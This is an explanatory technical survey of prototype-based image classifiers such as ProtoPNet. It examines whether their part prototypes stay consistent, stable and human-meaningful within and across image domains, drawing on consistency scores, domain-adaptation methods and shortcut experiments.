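# Whether Prototypes Learned in One Domain Keep Their Meaning in Another

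## What is a prototype, and what would it mean for it to keep its meaning?

Prototype-based image classifiers label a picture by comparing it with examples from their training data. The models discussed here compare parts of pictures. For example, a model might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because one patch of the photograph resembles the head of a clay-colored sparrow in the training set and another patch resembles a wing. The stored vector behind each such example is called a prototype. Researchers value these models because users can inspect a neural network's decision by viewing each patch beside the training example it matched. However, a model trained on photographs may later be used on drawings, and a prototype that matched heads in the photographs may match something else in the drawings, even when the model still labels the bird correctly.

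Classifying inputs by comparing them with stored cases is much older than neural networks. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps all its labelled examples and gives a new input the label of the closest ones, while a prototype method keeps only a small set of representative cases. Both need a measure of closeness. Comparing raw pixels works poorly because moving an object slightly to the left changes most of them. Modern versions therefore compare features, the lists of numbers that a trained network computes from an image.

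### How ProtoPNet compares parts

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, the framework for most later models of this kind. Its main test used photographs of 200 bird species. The backbone, a convolutional network, first turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid with one feature vector at each position. Each position corresponds to a patch of the image roughly 32 pixels across, although its vector also depends on pixels outside that patch.

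A prototype is a vector of the same length as these feature vectors. Chen and colleagues gave each species ten, so the bird model has 2,000. For each prototype the model computes the squared distance d to each of the 49 patches and turns it into a similarity score:

$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$$

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the match is exact. With ε = 0.0001 and natural logarithms, an exact match scores 9.21, a distance of d = 0.1 scores log(1.1/0.1001), or about 2.40, d = 1 scores about 0.69, and d = 10 scores about 0.10. The score therefore drops steeply near an exact match and is almost flat far from it.

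The 49 scores for one prototype form its activation map, and the model keeps only the highest. Even a picture without a wing has a patch that comes closest to the wing prototype, so the position of the peak means little unless one also reads the score.

The last layer computes a total for each class by multiplying each prototype's score by a weight for that class and adding the results. At the start of training, the weight is 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 on a head prototype of that species and 1.447 on a head prototype of Brewer's sparrow. Under the ε above, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.019 and 0.31. In another example, a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 on a head prototype and 4.392 on a wing prototype of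 its own species. At the starting weights, these two scores would add 10.9 to that species' total and subtract about 5.4 from every other species' total.

Training begins with the backbone and the prototypes, while the last layer stays fixed. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, the objective has two terms, a cluster cost and a separation cost:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p\,\in\,P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z\,\in\,f(x_i)} \|z-p\|^2 \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p\,\notin\,P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z\,\in\,f(x_i)} \|z-p\|^2$$

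Here f(x) is the grid of patches z for a training image x, and P_y is the set of prototypes for the image's class. Lowering the cluster cost pulls at least one patch of every training image towards a prototype of the image's class. Lowering the separation cost pushes patches away from the prototypes of other classes.

Neither formula has a term for parts. Chen and colleagues trained with image labels alone, and the cluster cost falls just as far when the shared patch shows the branch where a species usually perches as when it shows the beak. They report that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as albatross heads or yellow wing stripes. They also found prototypes that matched background and describe a pruning step to remove them.

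After this stage a prototype is still a free vector, with no picture attached. Projection then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from any training image of the same class, so the prototype can be shown as part of that image. To draw the picture, Chen and colleagues enlarge the activation map to the size of the image and put a box around the pixels with the top five percent of activation values. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) point out in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* that this method assumes a position in the grid still corresponds to the same position in the image after all the layers of the backbone.

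Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, projection does not change the predicted label. If no prototype moves far, the total for the correct class can drop by at most m log((1+δ)(2−δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how far prototypes may move. The totals for wrong classes can rise by at most the same amount, so the prediction stays the same if the totals for the top two classes differ by at least twice that amount. The product inside the logarithm is never below 2, so with ten prototypes per class the guarantee requires a gap of at least about 13.9, which is large compared with the scores above. The guarantee covers only the predicted label, so a prototype could move from a wing to a tail without violating it.

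The last stage refits only the final layer, with a penalty that drives the −0.5 weights towards zero. The model then relies less on arguments like "this is species A because it lacks the marks of species B".

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such models, gives three reasons why people call ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear sum, its decision rests on the prototypes alone, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two still hold for a new kind of image, but the prototypes may no longer reflect meaningful parts of it.

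### Source domain, target domain and adaptation

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) defines a domain as a probability distribution over inputs and their labels. The source domain supplies the labelled training data, and the target domain is where the model has to work. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on.

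*Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) presented the Office-Home dataset, which has around 15,500 images of 65 kinds of object in four domains: art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs. A model might learn what a sink looks like from product pictures and then have to find sinks in clip art, where a few black lines stand for the basin and the metal has no shine.

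*VisDA* (Peng, Usman and colleagues, 2017) includes both rendered and real vehicles. Its source domain consists of 152,397 renderings of 3D models in 12 categories, among them car, bus, truck and train. Its target domains consist of crops from real photographs and video frames. After training on renderings alone, AlexNet, already an old network by then, reached 99.92% accuracy on renderings it had not seen and 28.12% on the photographs. For trucks, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 3.9%. The same network reached 87.26% when it trained on photographs, so it could learn to classify them.

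Labels for the target domain are often expensive, while unlabelled target images are easy to collect. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a model on labelled source data and unlabelled target data to make it work on the target domain. In the competition that went with Peng and colleagues' dataset, the top entry reached 92.8% on the video frames, against 30.81% for AlexNet without adaptation. Adaptation can therefore recover much of the lost accuracy, but these figures don't show whether the model still reaches its answers for the same reasons.

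Adversarial feature alignment is a widely used approach, and its standard example is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) of Ganin and colleagues. DANN trains two classifiers on the same features. One predicts the object's label from source images, and the other predicts the domain, such as product picture or clip art, from images of both domains. Each classifier learns to reduce its own error, but a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient passed from the domain classifier to the feature extractor. This trains the feature extractor to make the domains harder to tell apart while keeping what is useful for predicting labels. One can measure the result by training a new classifier to separate the domains. If its error rate is e, the estimated distance between the domains is 2(1 − 2e), which is 2 for perfect separation and 0 for guessing.

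Indistinguishable features do not guarantee even correct labels. Suppose that, in feature space, clip-art sinks land exactly where photographed flowers do, and clip-art flowers where photographed sinks do, in equal numbers. The domain classifier then does no better than chance, and the label predictor gets every clip-art image wrong. The theory behind DANN allows for this. Ganin and colleagues start from a bound by Ben-David and colleagues, in which the target error is at most the source error plus the distance between domains, terms for sample size, and a term β. Because β is at least the combined error of the best single classifier on both domains, a low target error is possible only if some classifier does well on both. The bound does not cover parts, and *Visualizing Transferred Knowledge* (Xiao, Ding and Liu, 2023) shows sink prototypes that fall on background in clip art after DANN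 has aligned the features.

Another common tool is the pseudo-label, a label that the model gives to an unlabelled target image and then trains on as if a person had supplied it. If the model wrongly labels a clip-art drawing a motorcycle, it trains on the drawing as a motorcycle, and the error feeds back into the model. Methods therefore filter the labels first. Gao, Ma and Xu (2023), in *Learning Transferable Conceptual Prototypes for Interpretable Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, make several altered copies of each target image. They keep a pseudo-label only if the model's confidence on the copies exceeds 0.97, most copies receive the same label as the original, and most also pass a check on which prototype they match best.

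### Part prototypes and class means

Work on domain adaptation also uses the word "prototype" for something quite different. In Pan, Yao and colleagues (2019), *Transferrable Prototypical Networks for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, the prototype of a class c is the average feature vector of all its images:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{x\in S_c} f(x)$$

In this formula, f(x) is a single vector for the whole image, and S_c is the set of images in class c. Pan and colleagues give each target image the label of the nearest source average and keep labels whose score is above 0.6. They then compute three averages for each class, one over the source images, one over the target images and one over both together. Training brings these three averages closer together.

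Such a class-mean prototype represents "motorcycle" as a whole and doesn't represent wheels separately. It has no activation map, because it averages vectors that each describe a whole image, so there is no patch to highlight. The class means from two domains can coincide even when the source vectors depend mostly on wheels and the target vectors mostly on riders. "Prototype" is still used in this sense. *Visual Distribution Anchoring for Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2026), for example, tests whether one can predict a target domain's class averages from the class names, without any target images. Such results help show whether classes align across domains, but they are at best indirect evidence about parts. In the rest of this discussion, "prototype" alone means a part prototype.

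### What "the same meaning" can refer to

Suppose a prototype comes from the front wheel of a rendered motorcycle, and the model is then given a photograph of a motorcycle. People tend to use "meaning" to cover three separate questions: where on the photographed motorcycle the prototype matches, whether a person would accept the match, and what the match contributes to the model's decision. A prototype can keep its meaning in one of these senses and lose it in another.

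The prototype keeps its part if its best match in the photograph is also a wheel. Checking this requires images with annotated parts. Within a single domain, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, use a consistency score, which is the share of prototypes that fall on the same annotated part in most images of their class. Across domains, the evidence is often weaker. For example, Gao and colleagues write that one of their aeroplane prototypes represents the fuselage in both renderings and photographs, but they support this with selected pictures and give no count.

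Only people can judge whether a match looks right to them. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense to humans only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when a person would see them as similar. Their experiments produce cases where the network gives a high score to patches that look different to a person, and cases where it gives a low score to patches that look alike. The scores also track human judgement poorly on ordinary images. *HIVE* (2021), a study with human participants, found a correlation of 0.06 between people's similarity ratings and the scores of ProtoTree, a model that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, and no significant relation for ProtoPNet. So a high similarity score in the target domain is weak evidence that a user would see the same similarity.

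A prototype's role is its effect on the decision. Xiao and colleagues test this by setting a prototype's weight in the last layer to zero and recording how much accuracy falls in each domain. If removing the wheel prototype greatly reduces accuracy on rendered motorcycles but has no effect on photographed ones, the prototype has lost its role in photographs, whichever part of the image it matches.

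Each of these can hold without the others. A clip-art wheel and a photographed wheel are the same part, but a person who sees only the two cropped patches may find it hard to match a black ring with a piece of grey rubber. A round headlamp may look like a small wheel, although it is a different part. A prototype can still match wheels in the target domain but lose its role there, because the bicycles in that domain have wheels that match it equally well.

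All three can also fail while the label stays correct. In the following invented example, a motorcycle class has two prototypes, each with weight 1, and the only rival class is bicycle.

| | Rendered motorcycle (source) | Photographed motorcycle (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel prototype | 4.0, on the front wheel | 0.7, on the road surface |
| Handlebar prototype | 0.5, on the handlebar | 3.0, on the rider's jacket |
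| Total for motorcycle | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Total for bicycle | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The model answers "motorcycle" both times, but in the photograph neither prototype is on its part, and nobody would say that a jacket looks like a handlebar. The label also depends on a different prototype in each image. Without the wheel prototype, the rendering's total drops to 0.5 and bicycle wins, while the photograph's total is still 3.0. Removing the handlebar prototype changes the photograph's label but not the rendering's. If every photographed motorcycle came with a rider in a similar jacket, the model could classify all of them correctly, and accuracy figures would not reveal the problem. The model may also choose the wrong class when its prototypes fall on the right parts of a photograph, because classes such as buses and trucks share most of their parts.

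Of the three, sameness of part is the natural place to start. Showing a user the pair of pictures implies at least that both contain the same part, and others can check this against annotations rather than rely on anyone's impression. Sameness of part is not sufficient, because an explanation that points to the right wheel is still misleading if the wheel did not affect the answer.

### Where a change of meaning can come from

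How well a prototype matches an image depends on the image, the backbone that turns it into features, and the prototype's vector. Any of these can change, and the remedy depends on which one changed.

In the simplest case, only the images change. Someone trains a ProtoPNet on renderings, freezes it and shows it photographs. Its weights and prototypes stay the same, but a photographed wheel yields a different feature vector from a rendered one, and some other patch may lie closer to the prototype.

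Further training may also have changed the network itself. A prototype is a point in the backbone's feature space and has no meaning apart from that backbone. For example, the wheel patch of a training image might lie at a squared distance of 0.02 from its prototype, for a score of about 3.9. If an update to the backbone moves that patch to a distance of 0.5, the score falls to about 1.1, and the peak may move to another part of the same image. *ICICLE* (2023), which deals with models that learn new classes one batch after another, tries to counter what it calls "interpretability concept drift" by penalizing changes in the prototypes' similarity scores.

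Finally, projecting a prototype onto a new patch replaces both its vector and its picture. Xiao and colleagues project only onto source images, so the user always sees an example with a reliable label. Gao and colleagues also allow patches from pseudo-labelled target images, starting with the 120th of 250 passes through the training data. This can give a prototype a picture that suits the target better, but a single wrong pseudo-label can put a piece of a bicycle among the motorcycle prototypes.

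Adaptation methods often mix these changes. In Gao and colleagues' method, the backbone, the prototypes and the set of pseudo-labelled images all change together, so a difference between early and late matches has no single cause. Xiao and colleagues adapt the backbone first, freeze it, and only then learn prototypes. Comparing their source and target matches isolates the effect of the images, but it cannot show what adaptation did to a prototype, because there were no prototypes before adaptation. Separating the causes requires varying one thing at a time. A study could compare one frozen model on two sets of images, an old and a new backbone on the same images with the same prototype vectors, or one backbone on the same images just before and after projection.

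## Does a prototype pick out one part even in its own source domain?

We can only tell whether a prototype keeps its meaning across domains if it picks out one part in its source domain. If a motorcycle prototype peaks on the front wheel in some renderings and on the seat or the floor in others, it has no single part to compare with the part it picks out in photographs. Someone who compared one rendering with one photograph might conclude that the part had changed between domains, even though it varied just as much among the renderings.

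Papers on these models long relied on a few example pictures to show that each prototype stands for one part. Huang and colleagues used counts instead. They worked mainly with CUB-200-2011, the set of bird photographs used in ProtoPNet's main test, because each photograph has marked points for up to 15 parts: back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, nape, tail, throat, and the left and right eye, leg and wing.

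### How the consistency score works

Take one prototype and one test photograph of its species. Huang and colleagues enlarge the activation map to the size of the photograph, find its highest point and centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on it. Every part whose marked point lies inside the box counts as a hit. They repeat this for all test photographs of the species, usually around 30, and compute a share of hits for each part i:

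$$a_i = \frac{\sum_x o_i(x)}{\sum_x u_i(x)}$$

Here o_i(x) is 1 if part i lies inside the box in photograph x, and u_i(x) is 1 if part i is visible in that photograph. Otherwise they are 0. A prototype is consistent if its largest share is at least 0.8, and the consistency score is the proportion of consistent prototypes among all M prototypes:

$$S_{con} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{p} \mathbb{1}\left[\max_i a_i^{p} \ge 0.8\right]$$

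If the beak is visible in all 30 photographs, a prototype needs 24 hits on it to pass, and one with 23 fails.

Dividing by only the photographs in which a part is visible matters a good deal for birds. Suppose 15 photographs show a bird's left side and 15 its right, and a prototype always peaks on the wing that faces the camera. Its share for each wing would be 0.5 if divided by all 30 photographs, and it would fail, but its share is 1 when divided by the 15 that show that wing. A weakness of the rule is that it sets no minimum number of photographs. If the left leg is visible in only two, two hits are enough for a share of 1, whatever the prototype matches in the other 28.

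"One part" is also a fairly loose standard. The box covers about a tenth of a 224 by 224 image, and on a bird's head it can include the beak, forehead, crown and an eye together, so a prototype that matches the beak in some images and the eye in others may still pass. A prototype that always matches the branch under the bird fails because the branch has no label.

### Stability under noise

The stability score covers a different weakness. A prototype might land on the head in most photographs and still jump to the tail when the pixels change slightly. Huang and colleagues add random noise ξ with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each test photograph and check whether the box still contains exactly the same set of parts:

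$$S_{sta} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{p}\frac{1}{|I_p|}\sum_{x\in I_p}\mathbb{1}\left[o^{p}(x)=o^{p}(x+\xi)\right]$$

I_p is the set of test photographs of the prototype's class, and o^p(x) is the full list of hits and misses. There is no 0.8 threshold, so every photograph counts. A small shift that moves the throat out of the box counts as a failure even if the beak stays inside. A box on bare background both times counts as a success, because both lists contain only misses and are therefore equal. This makes stability hard to interpret without consistency.

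In their supplement, Huang and colleagues try two variants of their stability test. The first ignores the parts and requires the old and new boxes to overlap by at least 0.8 (the area they share divided by the total area they cover). For boxes of this size, that allows a sideways shift of at most 8 pixels, much less than the 32 pixels between neighbouring positions in ProtoPNet's grid. The second replaces random noise with noise computed to lower the highest values in the activation map and raise the lowest. With a ResNet34 backbone, ProtoPNet's stability is 53.8 in the original version, 35.1 with the overlap rule and 26.2 with the targeted noise.

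### What the bird photographs showed

Huang and colleagues tested ProtoPNet and an improved model of their own on five standard convolutional backbones. All figures are percentages.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet: consistency | Stability | Accuracy | Improved model: consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0 |
| ResNet152 | 28.3 | 56.7 | 78.0 | 62.1 | 70.8 | 85.1 |
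| VGG19 | 31.6 | 60.4 | 78.0 | 56.5 | 63.5 | 82.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 24.9 | 58.9 | 80.2 | 68.1 | 67.6 | 85.4 |
| DenseNet161 | 21.2 | 58.2 | 80.1 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 86.5 |

A score of 15.1 means that about 300 of the 2,000 prototypes consistently pick out one part. Even with VGG19, ProtoPNet's best backbone, more than two thirds of its prototypes don't. By this measure, most of them have no single part that could carry over to another domain.

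The problem extends beyond birds and convolutional networks. On PartImageNet, a dataset of 158 categories with 41 kinds of labelled part, Huang and colleagues found consistency of 10.6 to 27.3 for ProtoPNet and 34.5 to 55.3 for their own model. On the bird images, ProtoPNet scored 12.3 to 27.3 when used with three vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

Their improved model shows where some of the inconsistency comes from. On ResNet34, most of the gain came from fairly simple changes. They compared vectors by inner product instead of squared distance, added a penalty that pushes the prototypes of one class apart, and changed several training settings, which together raised consistency from 15.1 to 52.9.

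A second change lets each prototype count only towards its own class, which brought the score to 67.5. In ProtoPNet, a prototype for the wing of a chipping sparrow has to respond to that wing but not to the nearly identical wing of a field sparrow, and these two requirements conflict during training. Early layers of a network preserve the layout of the image better than late ones, so Huang and colleagues also train the late layers to reproduce the pattern of similarities between positions found in an early layer. This last change added another 3.1 points.

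As a trade-off, the improved model omits projection, so its prototypes are not exact copies of training patches, as Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*. The picture beside such a prototype shows only something close to it.

### Does higher accuracy mean more consistent prototypes?

Huang and colleagues describe both scores as strongly and positively correlated with accuracy. On each backbone, the more accurate prototype models generally had higher scores. On ResNet34, for example, ProtoTree had 70.1% accuracy and a consistency of 10.0, while the improved model had 84.0% accuracy and a consistency of 70.6. Within ProtoPNet, species with a larger share of consistent prototypes had higher accuracy, and consistency rose during training. Huang and colleagues give plots and rankings for these relationships, but no correlation coefficient.

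The evidence is weaker than it sounds. The models differ in many ways at once, and almost anything that improves during training will correlate with accuracy. Across the five ProtoPNet rows in the table, the correlation between consistency and accuracy is about −0.57. Five points are too few to prove much, but they do not support a general rule. Huang and colleagues also combined the outputs of five ProtoTree models whose backbones were pretrained on wildlife photographs. The combination had a consistency of 16.8 and an accuracy of 87.2%, higher than that of any model in the table.

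There is also a reason in principle to keep the two apart. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, start from an ordinary trained classifier, which has one weight vector v for each class, and split that vector into k prototypes:

$$v = \tilde p_1 + \tilde p_2 + \dots + \tilde p_k$$

Tan and colleagues find candidate prototypes by factorizing the features of the class's images into non-negative components, and then distribute the remainder of v among them. Because the prototypes add up exactly to v, the predictions stay the same. They report that these prototypes are more consistent and stable than those of earlier models on five backbones. But v can be split in infinitely many ways, all with the same accuracy, and only some of them give prototypes that correspond to parts. So high accuracy, even in the source domain, is not evidence that the prototypes correspond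 to parts.

### Newer models

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) uses five output channels for each class, and each channel serves as a prototype. At every position in the grid, the values of all channels sum to 1, so a high value for one channel leaves little for the others. The model takes each channel's highest value across the grid and compares the resulting list with a fixed target for each class. No channel is tied to a single training patch. Users instead see where the channel peaks in several images.

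On the birds, OPAL reached a consistency of 50.5 and a stability of 75.9. Carretero and colleagues compare it with these models, taking earlier published figures where they could:

| Model | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPShare (merges similar prototypes after training) | 9.9 | 58.8 |
| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoPool (classes share prototypes) | 35.7 | 58.4 |
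| PIP-Net (learns from altered copies of each image) | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |
| LucidPPN (handles colour and shape separately) | 71.2 | 66.3 |

OPAL comes second in both columns, but the table omits Huang and colleagues' improved model, which scored at least 56.5 for consistency on every convolutional backbone. The backbones also differ between rows, so a gap of a few points means little. ProtoPNet's 28.3 is its result on ResNet152, and it scored only 15.1 on ResNet34.

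The way the models were trained probably contributed to the two best scores in the table. LucidPPN uses part masks from a separate network that discovers object parts, and Carretero and colleagues suggest that this helps explain its consistency. PIP-Net learns to assign two altered views of the same patch to the same prototype, which is close to what the stability score measures. It is by far the most stable model in the table, yet about half its prototypes are inconsistent.

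Carretero and colleagues also removed the competition between channels and the step that keeps only each channel's peak. Accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, while consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1. This comparison is cleaner than one between separate models, and it again shows part matching getting much worse while accuracy barely changes.

### Objections to the scores

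Carmichael and colleagues call the fixed box a notable weakness because it stays at 72 by 72 pixels for every network. A larger box would include more marked points and could only raise the consistency score. They use the fixed box anyway to make their results comparable with earlier ones. That is a fair reason to use it for ranking models, but it doesn't justify treating a score of 50 or 70 as an absolute measure of how many prototypes have a meaning.

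Because of the 0.8 cut-off, a model whose prototypes all hit one part in 79% of photographs scores 0, while one whose prototypes all reach 80% scores 100. Schlinge and colleagues drop the threshold and average the shares over the parts instead, but this penalizes prototypes that pick out a single part. With all 15 parts in the average, a prototype whose box always contains only the beak scores 1/15, or about 7%, while one whose box always covers the whole bird scores 100%. Averaging each prototype's largest share would record near misses without this penalty.

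The part labels are also too coarse. Their fifteen points cannot describe a wing bar or an eye ring, so a prototype that follows one of these precisely gets credit only for the nearest label. Of the five fine-grained datasets that Carretero and colleagues use, only the bird images have part annotations.

A high consistency score also doesn't require the prototypes to pick out different parts. If all ten prototypes of a species sit on the head, all ten are consistent. Carretero and colleagues measure this overlap separately, with a figure that is 0 when all five prototypes of a class peak at different grid positions and 100 when they all peak at the same one. It was 1.7 on average for OPAL on the birds, and 77.3 for a version without competition between channels.

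A prototype might also score well because of where it peaks in the picture, rather than because it recognises a part. Huang and colleagues crop each photograph to the bird, so a prototype that always peaked at the centre might often hit the same part by chance, and the formula doesn't correct for this. Carmichael and colleagues did not crop their photographs and still obtained scores of up to 69.5, so cropping can't fully explain high scores.

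### Which pixels produced the match?

Both scores assume that the peak of the enlarged activation map lies over the pixels that produced the match. Carmichael and colleagues dispute this because, in most networks used for these models, every feature vector depends on the entire image. Even in VGG19, each vector depends on about 70% of the image on average.

Their own model, PixPNet, cuts the backbone off at an earlier layer, so that each vector depends on a smaller area, and calculates exactly which pixels are in that area. For the consistency score they shrink the area to the usual 72 by 72 pixels, so only the position of the box differs from the older method. With a shortened VGG16, the same trained network scored 69.5 when they placed the box by this calculation and 44.1 when they placed it by enlarging the activation map. With a shortened ResNet50, however, the new method scored lower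 than the older one, at 47.9 against 53.5.

To test which method better identified the pixels behind the similarity score, they started from a random image and restored the photograph's pixels in the order given by each heat map. With the shortened VGG16, the score reached its original value after 32.0% of the pixels were restored under their method and 55.5% under the older one, which supports their placement of the box. But a vector in that network still depends on about half the image on average. In a version based on VGG13, each vector depends on less than a tenth of the image and consistency is similar at 66.9, but accuracy falls from 79.8% to 75.3%.

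In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) test the same assumption by changing the image. For each bird photograph, they take the prototype with the highest score and draw a box around the top tenth of its activation values. They alter only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps chosen to lower that prototype's score. If the score depended only on what the user sees in the box, it would not change. In ProtoPNet with ResNet34, the score fell by 23.7% on average, and the model's accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%. In some cases the box also moved.

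The size of this effect varies between models. In TesNet, which compares vectors by projection instead of distance, the prototype's score fell by only 3.4%, but accuracy still dropped from 81.6% to 75.8%.

These are worst cases because the changes, unlike ordinary backgrounds, are designed to do damage. But they prove that a prototype's match score depends on pixels the user is not shown. A prototype can have a perfect consistency score for the head even if its match depends partly on the leaves behind the head. This matters for transfer because moving from photographs to drawings changes the surroundings of every part.

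Sacha and colleagues reduced this dependence with two changes to training. They pass each training image through the network twice, masking everything outside the highlighted region the second time, and penalize differences between the two activation maps. They also cover random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. Together, these changes shrank the fall in ProtoPNet's score from 23.7% to 1.7%, while its accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed practically the same, at 76.5%.

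Schlinge and colleagues change how prototypes are visualized without changing the network. They trace each similarity score back through the layers to the pixels that contributed to it, and draw the box around the most relevant ones. Two consistency scores can therefore differ because of the prototypes, the formula or the method of drawing the box, so a comparison between domains has to use the same formula and the same method of drawing the box.

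### Do people see the similarity?

Part labels cannot show whether a match looks convincing. Two heads may both be labeled "crown" even though one is striped and the other plain. Huang and colleagues prefer annotations to human ratings because ratings are laborious and subjective. That is a good reason to use annotations to measure whether two parts are the same, but ratings are still needed to test the claim that "this looks like that", because it is about what people see.

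HIVE found little support for that claim when it tested ProtoTree and ProtoPNet with human participants. Drawing on earlier user studies, Schlinge and colleagues add that confirmation bias and personal interpretation make it hard for people to correctly guess a model's prediction from its explanation.

Inconsistency may explain some of this disagreement. ProtoTree and ProtoPNet have low consistency scores, so the same prototype may match a wing in one image and a foot in another, and people can't be expected to see those as similar. People might agree more often with a model whose prototypes stay on one part, but they might still disagree, because a network can match two heads by features that a person would not notice or would not consider a similarity.

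## Are prototypes matched by object part or by colour, texture and image quality?

The picture beside a prototype shows a patch, but not which of the patch's properties the network uses. A patch from a yellow wing has a colour, an outline and a fine pattern of feathers, and it may also contain faint marks from image compression. The network may use any mixture of these. Among photographs of one species this hardly matters, because the yellow, the outline and the feathers appear together. A prototype that depends on the outline and one that depends on yellow could therefore both have perfect consistency scores in the source domain. A pencil sketch has the outline but not the yellow, so the prototype that depends on the outline may still match the wing, while the one that depends on yellow peaks on whatever patch happens to come closest.

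*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) addresses the user's question "is it comparing the color or the shape?" by showing several training patches for each prototype. If the patches share only a shade of blue, the user can guess that the shade matters. But this works only if the patches vary. If every yellow wing in the training set also has the same outline, the user can't tell from ten patches, any more than from one, whether colour or shape matters. Someone then has to change one property while keeping the others fixed to find out.

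### Changing one property at a time

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, did this with a ProtoPNet trained on the bird photographs. They made five altered versions of each image:

- For contrast, they blended the image with its average grey value.
- For saturation, they blended it with a greyscale copy of itself.
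- For hue, they shifted the hue of every pixel.
- For shape, they warped the image by shifting pixels along sine waves.
- For texture, they applied a denoising filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly preserves outlines.

They tuned the strength of each change so that all five moved the network's features by the same distance on average. The importance of property i for prototype j in image k is then the fall in similarity score:

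$$\phi_{i,j,k} = g_{j,k} - \hat g_{i,j,k}$$

Here g is the score on the original image and ĝ is the score on the altered one. To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average these falls over the training images, weighting each by the original score. The weights matter because most images contain nothing that matches a given prototype. Suppose a change of hue lowers the score from 4.0 to 1.0 in an image that shows a wing matching the prototype, and from 0.2 to 0.1 in one that doesn't. The plain average of the two falls is 1.55, while the weighted average is 2.86.

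Across the 2,000 prototypes, contrast and saturation had only a moderate influence, while the importance of shape, texture and especially hue varied widely between prototypes. A change of colour could therefore disrupt some of a model's prototypes but not others, and their pictures may not show which. For example, four prototypes of the white pelican look much the same to a person, but in one test photograph, one depended mostly on shape and contrast, another on texture, and the other two on hue.

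Some prototypes' pictures were misleading. Nauta and colleagues found that a prototype showing red webbed feet depended mostly on hue and very little on shape. Its best matches from other species were red feet, though a person might expect it to match webbed feet in general. Another prototype shows a red eye but also matched black-eyed birds strongly, because it responded to the light and dark stripes around the eye. In an ink drawing, the feet prototype would probably fail, while the eye prototype might still work if the artist drew the stripes.

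These examples are hand-picked. Nauta and colleagues also compared scores from training and test photographs and reported no significant difference, but their p-values are tiny, which would normally indicate a difference, so the result is hard to interpret. They acknowledge that the changes overlap, since denoising can alter shape slightly.

The main limitation for questions of transfer is that they kept the position of the patch fixed. They measured how much worse the original patch matched after the change, but did not record whether another patch now matched better. They also kept the changes much milder than a change to a pencil sketch, because extreme changes can make the network behave erratically.

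### Compression marks as a clue to the species

Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether a ProtoPNet would use the marks that JPEG compression leaves in a photograph, which people barely notice. They picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and compressed all images of those species at 20% quality, but not those of the others. Then they trained a model on each of three backbones. A similar difference between classes could arise by accident if their pictures came from different sources.

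For a test photograph of a compressed species, they took the prototype with the highest score on the compressed version and looked up its score on the original file. In the examples they show, the score dropped sharply although the two versions look alike. The prototypes with the highest scores also changed, so the model did not simply lower all its scores by the same amount. Hoffmann and colleagues give no average for the fall in scores, and they present their further examples as successful cases. The accuracy figures cover the whole test set:

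| Backbone | Ordinary training, original photographs | 100 species compressed: same compression at test | 100 species compressed: original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75% | 80.19% | 44.75% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58% | 82.14% | 46.12% |
| VGG-19 | 76.39% | 81.08% | 49.60% |

When the test images were compressed in the same way as the training images, accuracy was 2.6 to 4.7 points higher than after ordinary training, although compression removes detail. This is probably because the compression marks narrow 200 candidate species down to 100.

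On the original photographs, accuracy fell by 31 to 36 points, even though the birds' heads and wings were all still there. Half of the species look exactly the same in both test sets, so the whole drop must come from the other half. Since the species have similar numbers of test photographs, accuracy on the affected ones must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points.

Data augmentation removed most of the problem. In separate runs, Hoffmann and colleagues gave every training image a 50% chance of compression, which made the compression marks a much poorer clue to the species. Accuracy on the original photographs was then 76.32%, 77.70% and 76.30% for the three backbones, and only 1.1 to 1.7 points lower when half of the species were compressed. Augmentation changed accuracy on the original photographs only slightly, from 0.6 points better to 1.9 points worse than ordinary training, although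 Hoffmann and colleagues describe such countermeasures as reducing accuracy. The scores of the top prototypes also became less erratic, though some instability remained.

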